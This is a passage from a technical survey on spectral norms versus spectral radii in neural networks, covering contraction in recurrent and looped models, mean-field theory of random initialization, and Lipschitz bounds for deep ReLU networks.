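This rise and fall is called transient growth. The radius of 0.9 means that every signal eventually decays to zero, but a network that runs for 10 steps goes through only the rise, and its gradients can also grow 19-fold during backpropagation. The norm correctly limits growth in the first step but overstates it at every later step. The average gain per step also converges slowly to Gelfand's limit, and is still 0.908 after 1,000 steps.

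### What a norm below 1 guarantees

An activation function makes the spectral radius an even less reliable guide, because the Jacobian can then differ from step to step and the powers of W no longer describe the network. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Its square is zero, so its spectral radius is 0, and without an activation function two steps map every signal to zero. With ReLU, W maps the signal (1, 0) to (2, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0), and the signal doubles at every later step too.

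A bound on γ‖W‖ still works when the layer includes an activation function, because it limits every step wherever the signal lies. If γ‖W‖ is below 1, the contraction mapping theorem applies. Stefan Banach proved this theorem in the 1920s. If a map from n-dimensional space to itself has Lipschitz constant K below 1, it has exactly one fixed point (a point the map leaves unchanged), and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from every start.

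Each application multiplies the distance between successive iterates by at most K, so the total length of the steps remaining after step t is at most Kᵗ/(1 − K) times the length of the first step. For K = 0.9 and t = 100, that is at most 0.03 percent of the first step. The bound goes to zero as t grows, so the iterates converge. There cannot be two fixed points, because the map would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction has to shrink it.

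The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Buehlmaier iterated h ← 0.368h + tanh(gWh + e) with a random 8 × 8 matrix W of norm 5.39, a fixed vector e and an adjustable gain g. The theorem guarantees convergence when 0.368 + 5.39g < 1, or g < 0.117. The iteration converged for gains up to 0.25 and did not converge from 0.30 upwards. The bound assumes that tanh has its maximum slope of 1 everywhere, but the slopes near the fixed point are smaller.

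The spectral radius becomes informative again near a fixed point, where the Jacobian J is nearly the same at every step, so Gelfand's formula applies to J. If ρ(J) is below 1, every sufficiently small disturbance eventually decays to zero, and the fixed point is locally stable. If ρ(J) is above 1, some disturbances grow. Local stability does not prevent growth in the first few steps, determine behavior far from the fixed point, or rule out other fixed points.

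### Echo states and fading memory

A recurrent network receives a new input xₜ at each step and computes hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ), where h is its state and U is a second weight matrix. The state may never settle if the inputs keep changing. But if γ‖W‖ is below 1 and two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states shrinks by at least that factor at every step. The influence of the starting state therefore fades over time, as does the influence of each input.

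*The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) builds a method on this property. It defines an echo state network as one in which the history of inputs alone determines the current state. Training adjusts only the output weights, by linear regression. In one demonstration, a network of 100 tanh units with fixed random connections learned to turn a sine wave into half its seventh power, with a mean squared test error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

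Jaeger proves that a tanh network has echo states for all inputs if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is below 1, and that a spectral radius above 1 rules them out if zero is an allowed input and each entry of the state may start anywhere between −1 and 1. Multiplying the weight matrix by a constant scales both quantities, which can leave a range of scales where neither condition applies. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), this range is 0.19 to 1.11.

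Jaeger reported that, in practice, networks had echo states almost all the way up to the top of the range, and called the singular-value condition "very restrictive". That experience was with randomly connected networks and does not extend to every matrix. For example, suppose a network of tanh units uses the earlier matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a constant input of 2 to the first unit and −10 to the second. The second unit stays near −1, which cancels the constant input to the first unit, so the first unit follows x ← tanh(2x), like the tanh network with weight 2 in the previous section. The value it settles at depends on its starting value, so the network lacks echo states even though its spectral radius is 0.

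Inputs can also make a network forget its initial state when the spectral norm is too large to guarantee it. Jaeger's example is the same single tanh unit with weight 2, which has two stable states at zero input. If the inputs always lie between 3 and 4, the unit stays where the slope of tanh is at most 0.42, so each step multiplies differences between states by at most 0.84.

### The objection that contraction forbids long memory

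*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) calls a recurrent model stable if each step contracts differences between states by some factor λ below 1, whatever the input. If each input contributes at most size 1 to the state, discarding everything older than k steps changes the state by at most λᵏ/(1 − λ). To keep that change below 0.01, keeping the last 66 inputs is enough when λ = 0.9, and the last 917 when λ = 0.99. A stable model therefore has limited memory, and a window of recent inputs can replace its recurrence.

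Part of the reply is that a factor close to 1 allows a long memory, though always a finite one, as these numbers show. The rest comes from experiments by Miller and Hardt, who trained plain recurrent networks without constraints, then retrained them with every singular value of W below 1. On predicting words in Wikipedia text, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 146.7 without the constraint and 143.5 with it. The scores were identical on music and on labelling words in travel queries, and the constraint raised the error on predicting characters by 0.1 bits per character.

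LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the state to keep, did perform worse under the constraint. Their perplexity on words rose from 95.7 to 113.2, and their error on characters from 1.4 to 1.9 bits. Miller and Hardt argue that this gap is illusory. They searched for the pairs of states that the unconstrained LSTMs separated most on real text, and found that those networks also contract, over blocks of about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. This is weaker than contraction at every step for every input, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that guaranteeing contraction at every step hurt performance, while the forgetting itself may have done little harm. The unconstrained networks also had vanishing gradients, so they were not using distant inputs much either. The experiments used single-layer networks on small benchmarks and did not include tasks that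 demand long memory, like the copying task of Vorontsov and colleagues.

Transient growth is another way around the objection. A matrix with a small spectral radius and a large spectral norm can keep a signal above its original size for dozens of steps, as the powers in the table do for 54, even though the signal eventually decays. Buehlmaier notes that Kerg and colleagues (2019) and Orhan and Pitkow (2020) designed recurrent networks to exploit this.

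If a looped network uses its input only to set the starting state and the loop is a contraction, every input leads to the same fixed point, so the network always gives the same answer. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves a related limit without assuming contraction: for almost all weights, such a loop has at most countably many fixed points, so the input can only select among points already determined by the weights. Where the loop converges to a point with spectral radius below 1, the gradient with respect to the input also vanishes exponentially.

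The remedy is to supply the input x again at every step. The loop h ← f(h, x) can then be a contraction for each x and still have a different fixed point for each x, and h doesn't need to retain the input between steps. A recurrent network that receives each item of a sequence only once can't use this remedy.

### Solving for the fixed point

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, take the fixed point as the output of the network. They use a root-finding algorithm to solve h = f(h, x) instead of running the loop a set number of times, and the result corresponds to a loop of unlimited depth. Training does not require storing the intermediate steps. The gradient at the solution involves the inverse of I − J, where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to h and I is the identity matrix.

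That inverse exists as long as 1 is not an eigenvalue of J, which a spectral radius below 1 ensures. A norm bound also limits the size of the inverse. If ‖J‖ ≤ K < 1, the inverse has norm at most 1/(1 − K), so for K = 0.9 it enlarges a gradient at most tenfold. A spectral radius of 0.9 gives no such limit. For example, if J has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), its spectral radius is 0.9, but the inverse of I − J has an entry of 500.

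### Looped transformers and the carried state

Looped transformers apply the same idea to the architecture behind most language models, usually with a set or randomly drawn number of loops. They have a record of unstable training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one loop as

h ← Ah + Be + R(h, e),

where h is the state, e the encoded input, and R the nonlinear work of the transformer layers. The matrix A, the carry, sets how much of the old state each loop keeps. Without R this is a linear recurrence, which is stable if ρ(A) is below 1. Earlier designs either fixed A at the identity, with radius 1, or let training choose it. When Prairie and colleagues trained a model with a free carry at several learning rates, the runs that diverged had learned a radius of 1 or more, and the runs that converged had kept it below 1.

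Prairie and colleagues' own model, Parcae, uses a diagonal carry whose entries always lie between 0 and 1. They describe this as a constraint on the spectral norm, which equals the spectral radius for a diagonal matrix. With the constraint, training converged at all five learning rates they tried, up to 0.001, while the unconstrained baseline converged only at the lowest, 0.0002. Parcae's perplexity was up to 6.3 percent lower than that of earlier looped models of the same size. The largest Parcae model has 1.3 billion parameters.

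The constraint covers only the linear part of the loop. Normalizing the layers' inputs caps the length of R's output at some constant B. Buehlmaier proves that in that case, if no entry of the carry exceeds a < 1, the state is never longer than its starting length plus B/(1 − a), and at least one fixed point exists. The theorem does not guarantee that the loop reaches a fixed point.

Trained looped models often settle when run for many loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models for 128 loops. Parcae, Huginn and a converted Llama model settled quickly, but Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that does not re-inject its input, kept drifting. In three converted models with no constraint on the carry, the carry's spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52, so training does not always push it towards 1.

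### Norm above 1, radius below 1

Buehlmaier measured both quantities for the whole loop, including the nonlinear part. The model was a small variant of Parcae with random weights, width 32, sequences of 16 tokens, and a single carry value shared by all channels. Buehlmaier ran the loop from ten random initializations at each of five carry values until it settled or reached 20,000 iterations, and computed the full Jacobian at each fixed point. The norm and radius below come from one initialization. The margin, 1 minus the radius, is the mean over all initializations that settled.

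| Carry | Norm of Jacobian | Radius of Jacobian | Mean margin | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.928 | 0.159 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.901 | 0.104 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.968 | 0.053 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 2 of 10 |

At every fixed point the spectral norm was above 1 and the spectral radius was below 1, so the contraction mapping theorem does not explain any of this convergence. At a carry of 0.3, a small disturbance can grow by 74 percent in one loop and still die out later.

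The norms above 1 are more informative than the spectral radii below 1. Iteration almost never settles at a fixed point with a spectral radius above 1, because even tiny rounding errors push the state away, so a search that iterates until the state settles was bound to find radii below 1. The norms could have fallen on either side of 1, and they were consistently above it only when all channels shared the same carry. When Buehlmaier gave the channels different carries, two of the tested mixtures had norms of 0.992 and 0.997.

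The margin shrinks as the carry grows. The model's layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's vector, so adding a constant to all channels of a token leaves R unchanged, and the loop multiplies that constant by the carry. The carry is therefore an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, and the margin can never exceed 1 minus the carry. Even one channel with a high carry shrinks the margin in much the same way. When all 32 channels had a carry of 0.5, the margin was 0.099 and settling took 168 iterations. Raising one channel's carry to 0.99 cut the margin to 0.009, and settling took 1,535 iterations.

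Increasing the width also narrowed the margin at a carry of 0.9. With 100 initializations per width, the mean margin fell from 0.021 at width 32 to 0.006 at width 256, roughly as the width to the power −2/3. The share of initializations that failed to settle rose from 17 to 29 percent. At a carry of 0.3, the margin stayed near 0.10 at every width. These networks were untrained. Buehlmaier trained models only up to width 32, whereas large language models have widths in the thousands. Whether the trend continues to that scale, or survives training there, is an open question.

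A stable fixed point is not necessarily a useful one. One model learned to copy a symbol across a gap in 8 loops, and training lowered the spectral radius at its fixed point from 0.84 to about 0.72. Its accuracy was 100 percent at 8 loops, 42 percent at 10, and at chance from 12 onwards. At the eighth loop the local spectral radius was still above 1. The model computed its answer during the transient and lost it as it approached the fixed point.

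### Conditions in other looped designs

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies the contraction theorem to a model that multiplies its state by a factor α between loops and stops when the state stops changing. If the layers have Lipschitz constant λ and αλ is below 1, the loop is a contraction with one fixed point for each input. The paper doesn't enforce this condition, because too strong a contraction limits what the model can compute. On some inputs, the state oscillates instead of settling.

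For those cases they replace the update with a weighted average of the old and new states. With weight η on the new state, an eigenvalue μ of the Jacobian becomes 1 − η(1 − μ). For example, an eigenvalue of −1.5, which makes the state overshoot further at every loop, becomes −0.25 at η = 0.5. The averaging does not change the fixed points, and for small enough η it makes a fixed point locally stable whenever all eigenvalues have real part below 1, even if the spectral radius is above 1.

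*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales down the layers' contribution to cap how far a weight update moves the output. Because all loops share their weights, one training update collects gradients from every loop and then acts in every loop, so its effect on the output can be larger by a factor of up to the number of loops. The scaling improved language models of GPT-2 size at every loop count above one. However, it does not make two different states approach each other, so it does not guarantee a fixed point.

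Training can also penalize the spectral radius. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, argue that constraining the norm is needlessly restrictive because a radius below 1 suffices for stability. They fine-tuned Ouro with such a penalty and a random number of loops. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 74.2 percent at 4 loops and 65.6 percent at 8, compared with 70.5 and 53.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy still fell with more loops, but by less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

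Their penalty also only approximates the spectral radius. Computing the eigenvalues of such a large Jacobian is impractical, so they multiply a random vector by the Jacobian, rescale the result, and measure the factor by which a second multiplication changes its length. For a normal matrix, this factor never exceeds the radius. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), starting from (0, 1), it is 1.78, about twice the radius of 0.9. On Jacobians as far from normal as the ones Buehlmaier measured, such a penalty also discourages short-term growth, which a penalty on the radius alone would allow.

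## Random weights: the worst direction and the typical direction

Training usually starts from random weights, drawn independently for each layer. Each layer then stretches different directions from the layer before it, so the eigenvalues of a single matrix no longer describe growth through the stack. But averages over random weights are easy to compute, and in wide networks they closely predict the typical gain. Random matrix theory also gives the worst-case gain, and both gains are far below the product bound.

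### The spectral norm of one Gaussian matrix

Let W be an n × n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. For an input of length 1 chosen without knowledge of W, each output is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. The squares of the n outputs add up to σ² on average. The standard deviation of this sum is √(2/n) times its average, or about 4.5 percent at width 1,000, so the typical gain, the factor by which W changes the input's length, is very close to σ.

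The spectral norm needs a different argument. Pennington and colleagues use the fact that, for large n, the average k-th power of the squared singular values is σ²ᵏ times the k-th Catalan number (the sequence 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on). High powers are dominated by the largest value, so the k-th root of this average approaches the largest squared singular value as k grows. The k-th root of the k-th Catalan number is 2.1 at k = 5 and 3.7 at k = 100, and its limit is 4. The largest squared singular value is therefore 4σ², and

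‖W‖ → 2σ as n → ∞.

An average over n singular values could miss a few outliers, but a separate theorem rules them out for Gaussian matrices. The singular values spread over the whole range from 0 to 2σ. At σ = 1, about 39 percent of them are above 1. Such a matrix preserves the length of nearly every vector chosen independently of it, but it doubles the length of vectors in one direction and shrinks vectors in another almost to zero.

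At any large width, the worst-case gain is twice the typical gain. Over L layers, the product bound is therefore at least 2ᴸ times the typical gain, even when every activation has its steepest slope.

### The typical gain with an activation function

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what an activation function does to this average. Their networks have Gaussian weights as above and Gaussian biases with variance σ_b². In a wide layer, each entry of h = Wx + b is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries look like draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and some variance q. The variance in the next layer is

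q_next = σ² · E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average over z. For tanh, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. This method is called mean-field theory, because it replaces the individual entries of a layer with their average statistics.

Now add a small random change u to the signal entering the layer. The matrix turns u into a vector whose entries have variance σ²‖u‖²/n, and the activation function multiplies each entry by its slope. A Gaussian matrix sends perpendicular vectors to independent outputs, and in a wide layer a random u is nearly perpendicular to the signal. The slopes, which depend on the signal, are therefore almost independent of Wu, and the average squared gain is the product of two averages:

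χ = σ² · E[φ′(√q* z)²].

χ is the square of the layer's typical gain. The product bound gives 4σ²γ² for the squared gain because it uses the steepest slope instead of the average one and the most-stretched direction instead of a random one. Since each layer's weights are drawn independently, the averages multiply, and the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian of L layers is χᴸ.

If χ is below 1, nearby inputs move closer together at every layer, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs separate, which they call the chaotic phase. At χ = 1, known as the edge of chaos or criticality, a typical small difference neither grows nor shrinks exponentially.

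*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that in the backward pass, the mean squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ per layer when all layers have the same width. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. This is an approximation because both passes use the same weights, but the predictions matched gradients in random networks on images of handwritten digits.

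In the ordered phase, the correlation between two signals approaches 1 over a characteristic depth of −1/ln χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training succeeded when the network was not much deeper than the characteristic depth. A very deep plain network must therefore start close to χ = 1 to train.

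Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, removes the critical point. Two copies of the same input with different dropped activations differ after one layer, so their correlation cannot stay at 1. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the characteristic depth is finite for every weight variance, even with very little dropout.

### Tanh networks without biases

For a tanh network with no biases, the product bound leaves much undecided about whether layers contract or expand signals. The maximum slope of tanh is 1, so the bound per layer is 2σ.

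| σ | Product bound per layer | χ | Typical gain per layer | Small differences between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | vanish |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 | vanish |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | shrink slowly |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.14 | 1.07 | grow |

When σ is below 1/2, the bound per layer is below 1, so every layer is a contraction. At σ = 0.4, 50 layers shrink the difference between any two inputs to at most 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001 percent, of its original length.

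When σ is between 1/2 and 1, the product bound exceeds 1, so it can't show that differences between signals vanish, but they still do. Tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, so for any two inputs chosen before the weights, each layer multiplies the mean squared distance between their signals by at most σ². At σ = 0.9, the root-mean-square difference after 50 layers is at most 0.5 percent of its original size, while the product bound allows growth by a factor of 6 × 10¹². The signals themselves also shrink to zero, as Poole and colleagues note, which puts every unit where tanh is steepest and makes χ exactly σ².

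At σ = 1, the mean-field equations give a variance q of about 1/(2l) after l layers, so the root-mean-square entry of h is still about 0.1 at layer 50. Small differences shrink in proportion to 1/√l, so they also decay as a power of the depth rather than exponentially.

Above σ = 1, the network lengthens short signals and shortens long ones, so the length settles at a non-zero value. At σ = 1.5, the root-mean-square activation settles near 0.6. A typical small difference between two signals grows by about 7 percent per layer, which makes it 26 times larger after 50 layers. The product bound for those layers is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. The growth stops when two signals that started close together are almost at right angles. Tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so the network separates inputs without its activations exploding.

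These ranges also explain why Jaeger's randomly connected networks had echo states almost up to the limit set by the spectral radius. By the circular law, a large Gaussian matrix has spectral radius σ, so that limit is σ = 1, where the typical gain also reaches 1. The singular-value condition holds only for σ below 1/2.

### The worst direction through many layers

The typical gain describes a random direction, so a different calculation is needed for the worst one. Consider L Gaussian matrices with σ = 1 and no activation function. This is also the Jacobian of a tanh network without biases at the zero input. Pennington and colleagues give the largest squared singular value of the product at large width:

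s² = (L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹ / Lᴸ.

With L = 1 this is 4, which agrees with the spectral norm of √4 = 2 for a single matrix. With L = 10 it is 28.5, so the worst-case gain is √28.5 ≈ 5.3.

| Layers L | Typical gain | Worst-case gain | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1 | 11.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

To reach the product bound, each matrix's output would have to line up with the direction the next matrix stretches most, which almost never happens when the matrices are independent. The input that the first matrix doubles comes out in an arbitrary direction relative to the second matrix, so the later layers leave its length nearly unchanged and the total gain is about 2. The input with the largest total gain is stretched by less than 2 in the first layer but by more than 1 in the later ones.

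For large L, s² is close to eL, where e ≈ 2.718, so the worst-case gain grows as the square root of the depth. In their discussion, Pennington and colleagues describe the largest singular value as growing linearly with depth, but their formula gives linear growth for its square.

Scaling the weights by σ multiplies the worst-case gain by σᴸ. In the tanh network with σ = 0.9 and 50 layers, the worst-case gain at the zero input is therefore 11.7 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.06, so every direction shrinks.

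The squared singular values of the product always average 1, but their variance is L, which explains the few strongly amplified directions that Saxe and colleagues found. A network at the edge of chaos can therefore have gradients of healthy average size and still lose the signal in most directions.

### He initialization and the worst input

ReLU sets about half the entries of a random signal to zero, which halves the mean squared activation and gives a mean squared slope of 1/2. So χ = σ²/2, and the critical value is σ² = 2. With zero biases, this is He initialization. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, confirm that it preserves the expected squared length of the signal at any width, not only in the infinite-width limit.

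The spectral norm of each matrix is then 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and the product bound grows as (2√2)ᴸ, reaching 32,768 for 10 layers and about 4 × 10²² for 50. The worst-case gain at a fixed input is far smaller. Pennington and colleagues find that the Jacobian's largest squared singular value is about 2eL, which gives a gain of roughly 16 at 50 layers.

The Lipschitz constant, however, depends on the worst input as well as the worst direction. An input chosen with knowledge of the weights might switch on the units that amplify it, and calculations at one fixed input cannot rule that out. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, bounded the constant over all inputs. For deep networks, their upper bound on its expected value still contained the factor (2√2)ᴸ, while their lower bound did not grow with depth, so the true growth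 could have been anywhere from none to exponential.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for networks without biases. They consider networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of width n. Hidden weights have variance 2/n, and output weights have variance 1. In the October 2026 version, they prove that with high probability the Lipschitz constant is

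K ≍ √(d · ln(eL)), provided that n ≳ d L⁶ ln(eL).

The symbol ≍ means equality up to a constant factor that does not depend on d, L or n, and ≳ means "at least a constant times". The factor √d comes from the scaling of the first and last layers, and Geuchen and colleagues explain that ordinary He initialization divides it out. The remaining factor, √ln(eL), is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.2 for fifty, so an attacker who may choose any input gains very little from extra depth.

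The logarithm comes from counting inputs. Two inputs at a small angle switch on almost the same ReLU units in every layer, so their gradients are nearly equal. At an angle of around 1/L, the differences add up to a substantial amount over L layers. The unit sphere of inputs holds roughly Lᵈ points that far apart, so the network has about Lᵈ substantially different gradients. The maximum of that many random quantities exceeds a typical one by an amount that depends on the square root of the logarithm of their number, √(d ln L).

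The upper bound on K requires only n ≳ d L⁴ ln²(eL). The proof of the matching lower bound came largely from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and Dirksen and colleagues then checked and rewrote it. An earlier version of the paper left open whether the logarithm was necessary or an artefact of the proof.

The √ln(eL) result is consistent with the √L growth of the worst-case gain above because the two cover different numbers of input directions. The √L result covers all n directions that can enter a square layer, including a few with exceptionally high gain. Dirksen and colleagues consider inputs with far fewer dimensions than the hidden layers. They prove that, at a fixed input, the hidden layers stretch any set of at most about n/L² dimensions, chosen independently of those layers' weights, by no more than a constant factor. Such a small set is very unlikely to come near the high-gain directions.

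For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and ten hidden layers, the width condition d L⁶ ln(eL) is about 2.6 billion. The condition for the upper limit alone gives about 86 million. Both figures leave out the unspecified constants. No practical network is that wide. The proof needs these conditions, but a narrower network may behave the same way, though the theorem doesn't establish that.

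The result is weaker for networks with biases. The lower bound holds for any biases, because at very large inputs they become negligible and the network behaves almost like one without them. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, the upper bound is of order √d(√L + √ln n), under somewhat different width conditions. The proof has to cover all inputs small enough for the biases to matter, a ball whose radius grows as 3ᴸ, and this replaces the logarithm of the depth in the bound with the depth itself. It is not known whether biases make the Lipschitz constant grow that fast, but even √L is far below the exponential growth of the earlier bound.

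### Orthogonal weights and dynamical isometry

Dynamical isometry requires every singular value of the Jacobian to be near 1, which is stricter than requiring χ = 1. Deep networks with Gaussian weights cannot meet this condition because the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values grows with depth. Orthogonal initialization sets each weight matrix to a random rotation multiplied by σ. All its singular values are then σ, so its worst-case gain equals its typical gain. Without activation functions and with σ = 1, the product of any number of layers is also a rotation, so isometry is exact.

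The activation function can spoil this. Pennington and colleagues calculate how much for functions whose slope is either 0 or 1, such as ReLU and hard tanh, which equals x between −1 and 1 and is flat outside. Let p be the fraction of units with slope 1. At criticality, for orthogonal weights and large depth, the largest squared singular value is approximately

s² ≈ e L (1 − p)/p.

For ReLU, p is 1/2 at every signal scale, so s² ≈ eL. At 200 layers, the worst-case gain is about 23 with orthogonal weights, compared with 33 for Gaussian weights. Orthogonal weights therefore help very little, and the initialization can't be tuned further because ReLU has only one critical setting, σ² = 2 with zero biases.

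Hard tanh is critical along a line of weight and bias variance combinations. As σ falls towards 1 along this line, the signals become smaller, fewer units reach the flat parts, and p approaches 1. If p is about 1 − 1/L, then s² is close to e at any depth, so the worst-case gain is about 1.65. For 200 layers, this requires 99.5 percent of units to be in the linear range, which a signal variance of q* ≈ 0.13 achieves. Ordinary tanh behaves similarly. The drawback of isometry is that the network starts out nearly linear.

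Orthogonal weights also lower the product bound. For 200 tanh layers with σ² = 1.05, the bound is about 130, compared with about 2 × 10⁶² for Gaussian weights of the same variance.

Pennington and colleagues tested whether isometry speeds up training. They trained fully connected networks of depth 200 and width 400 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps. Every setting started at or very near χ = 1, so none of them had exponentially vanishing or exploding gradients in the mean-field sense. They compared three cases, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights:

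| Activation | σ² | Bias variance | Effect of orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.05 | 0.00002 | much faster learning |
| tanh | 2 | 0.104 | little difference |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.00002 | little difference |

The orthogonal tanh network with σ² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The ranking was the same with four optimizers, each at its best learning rate. The tanh and ReLU networks differ in activation function as well as singular values, so the gap between Gaussian and orthogonal weights in otherwise identical tanh networks is stronger evidence of the singular values' effect. That gap appeared only where the theory predicted a large improvement in isometry.

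In further runs with orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach about 25 percent accuracy grew only as the square root of the depth. Learning was fastest and test accuracy highest with a small positive q*, which preserved isometry longer during training than q* = 0, the value required for perfect isometry at the start. None of these networks had the normalization or residual connections that most deep networks now have.

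Burkholz and Dubatovka make ReLU networks isometric at initialization by giving pairs of units exactly opposite weights, so that one unit receives a and its partner −a. Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, the next layer can recover the full signal from the pair, although one of the two units is always off. Networks initialized this way trained better than He-initialized ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. ReLU therefore prevents isometry for independent random weights and random rotations, but not for every set of weights.

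### Fluctuations at finite width

Mean-field theory takes the width to infinity first, so a layer's gain for a given signal is a fixed number. At finite width the gain fluctuates, and the fluctuations compound with depth.

Their size is easy to work out for ReLU with He initialization. The squared length of a layer's output, divided by that of its input, is the average over n units of 2·ReLU(z)², where each unit has its own standard normal z. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the squared gain of a layer has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Over L independent layers the mean is still 1, but the mean of the square becomes

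(1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n).

The ratio of depth to width therefore determines whether the mean-field prediction describes an individual network. At width 1,000 and depth 10, the squared length varies by about 23 percent between random draws. At width 400 and depth 200, the shape of the CIFAR-10 experiment, the squared length has a mean of 1, but the mean of its square is about 12, so its standard deviation is more than 3. A few networks amplify the signal greatly, and most shrink it. The median network shrinks the signal to about half its original length, although χ is exactly 1.

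Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved the general form for ReLU networks. The variance of the squared length grows exponentially in the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, so one very narrow layer can increase it as much as many wide ones. They describe this as a failure of early training that is separate from a wrong average gain and that no choice of weight variance can fix. The remedy is to make deeper networks wider.

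Burkholz and Dubatovka calculated the exact distribution of the signal's length. In an example with nine layers of width 200 and MNIST inputs, the average squared length stayed the same from layer to layer, while the distribution's tail of large values grew longer. They also showed that, with Gaussian weights, the distribution of a network's outputs depends on the inputs only through their lengths and the angles between them. This justifies the use of those quantities in mean-field theory, which is approximate because it replaces the distribution of each quantity with its average.

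### Other random weights

The results hardly depend on the weights being Gaussian, an assumption that simplifies the calculations. In *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) study ReLU networks whose weights have mean 0 and variance 2/n. They prove that the spectral norm of the Jacobian at a fixed input approaches its value for Gaussian weights as the width grows, if the weights are independent and no single weight is too large. The proof replaces the matrices with Gaussian ones a layer at a time and shows that each replacement barely changes the norm. It assumes that each ReLU is on or off with equal probability, independently of the other ReLUs and of the weights. This assumption matched their simulations when the weights were independent.

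One application is pruning, which removes weights to reduce the computation a network needs. Removing a random 90 percent of the weights leaves a tenth of the variance, so each layer's typical gain falls to √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and ten layers shrink the signal to about 0.001 percent of its original length. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.2 restores the variance and therefore the norm of the Jacobian.

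The correct scaling factor depends on how the pruning method selects weights. If it removes the smallest 90 percent rather than a random 90 percent, the remaining tenth of a Gaussian matrix carries about 44 percent of the variance, and the correct factor is about 1.5. Using the random-pruning factor of 3.2 would more than double the typical gain of each layer. In simulations at width 256, Dadoun and colleagues confirmed that the factor for random pruning fails to stabilize networks pruned by size. The correct scaling also made pruned networks considerably easier to train on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

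The theorem also holds for slightly correlated Gaussian weights, as long as the correlations within a layer of width n are much smaller than 1/(n^1.5 · ln n), which is about 0.00004 at width 256. In simulations at this width, correlations of about 0.00006 kept the Jacobian norm close to that of independent weights up to about 40 layers, while stronger correlations changed it.

The theorem assumes a fixed depth as the width goes to infinity, so it does not cover networks whose depth is a sizeable fraction of their width. At such depths, even networks with Gaussian weights depart from the mean-field prediction.

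## Trained networks: how far the bound lies from what is measured

Training makes the weight matrices depend on one another, because the gradient for each matrix passes through the matrices above it. Averages over independent random weights therefore no longer apply, and neighbouring layers could in principle align so that the network reaches its product bound. The stretch measured in trained networks is well below the bound, by a factor of about 3 in a tiny network and by dozens of orders of magnitude in a deep one.

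### Where the slack comes from

A stack reaches its product bound only if the direction u of each matrix's most-stretched output matches the direction v that the next matrix stretches most. The activation layer between them can scale the entries of u but can't rotate it freely, so some of the stretch disappears when u and v differ.

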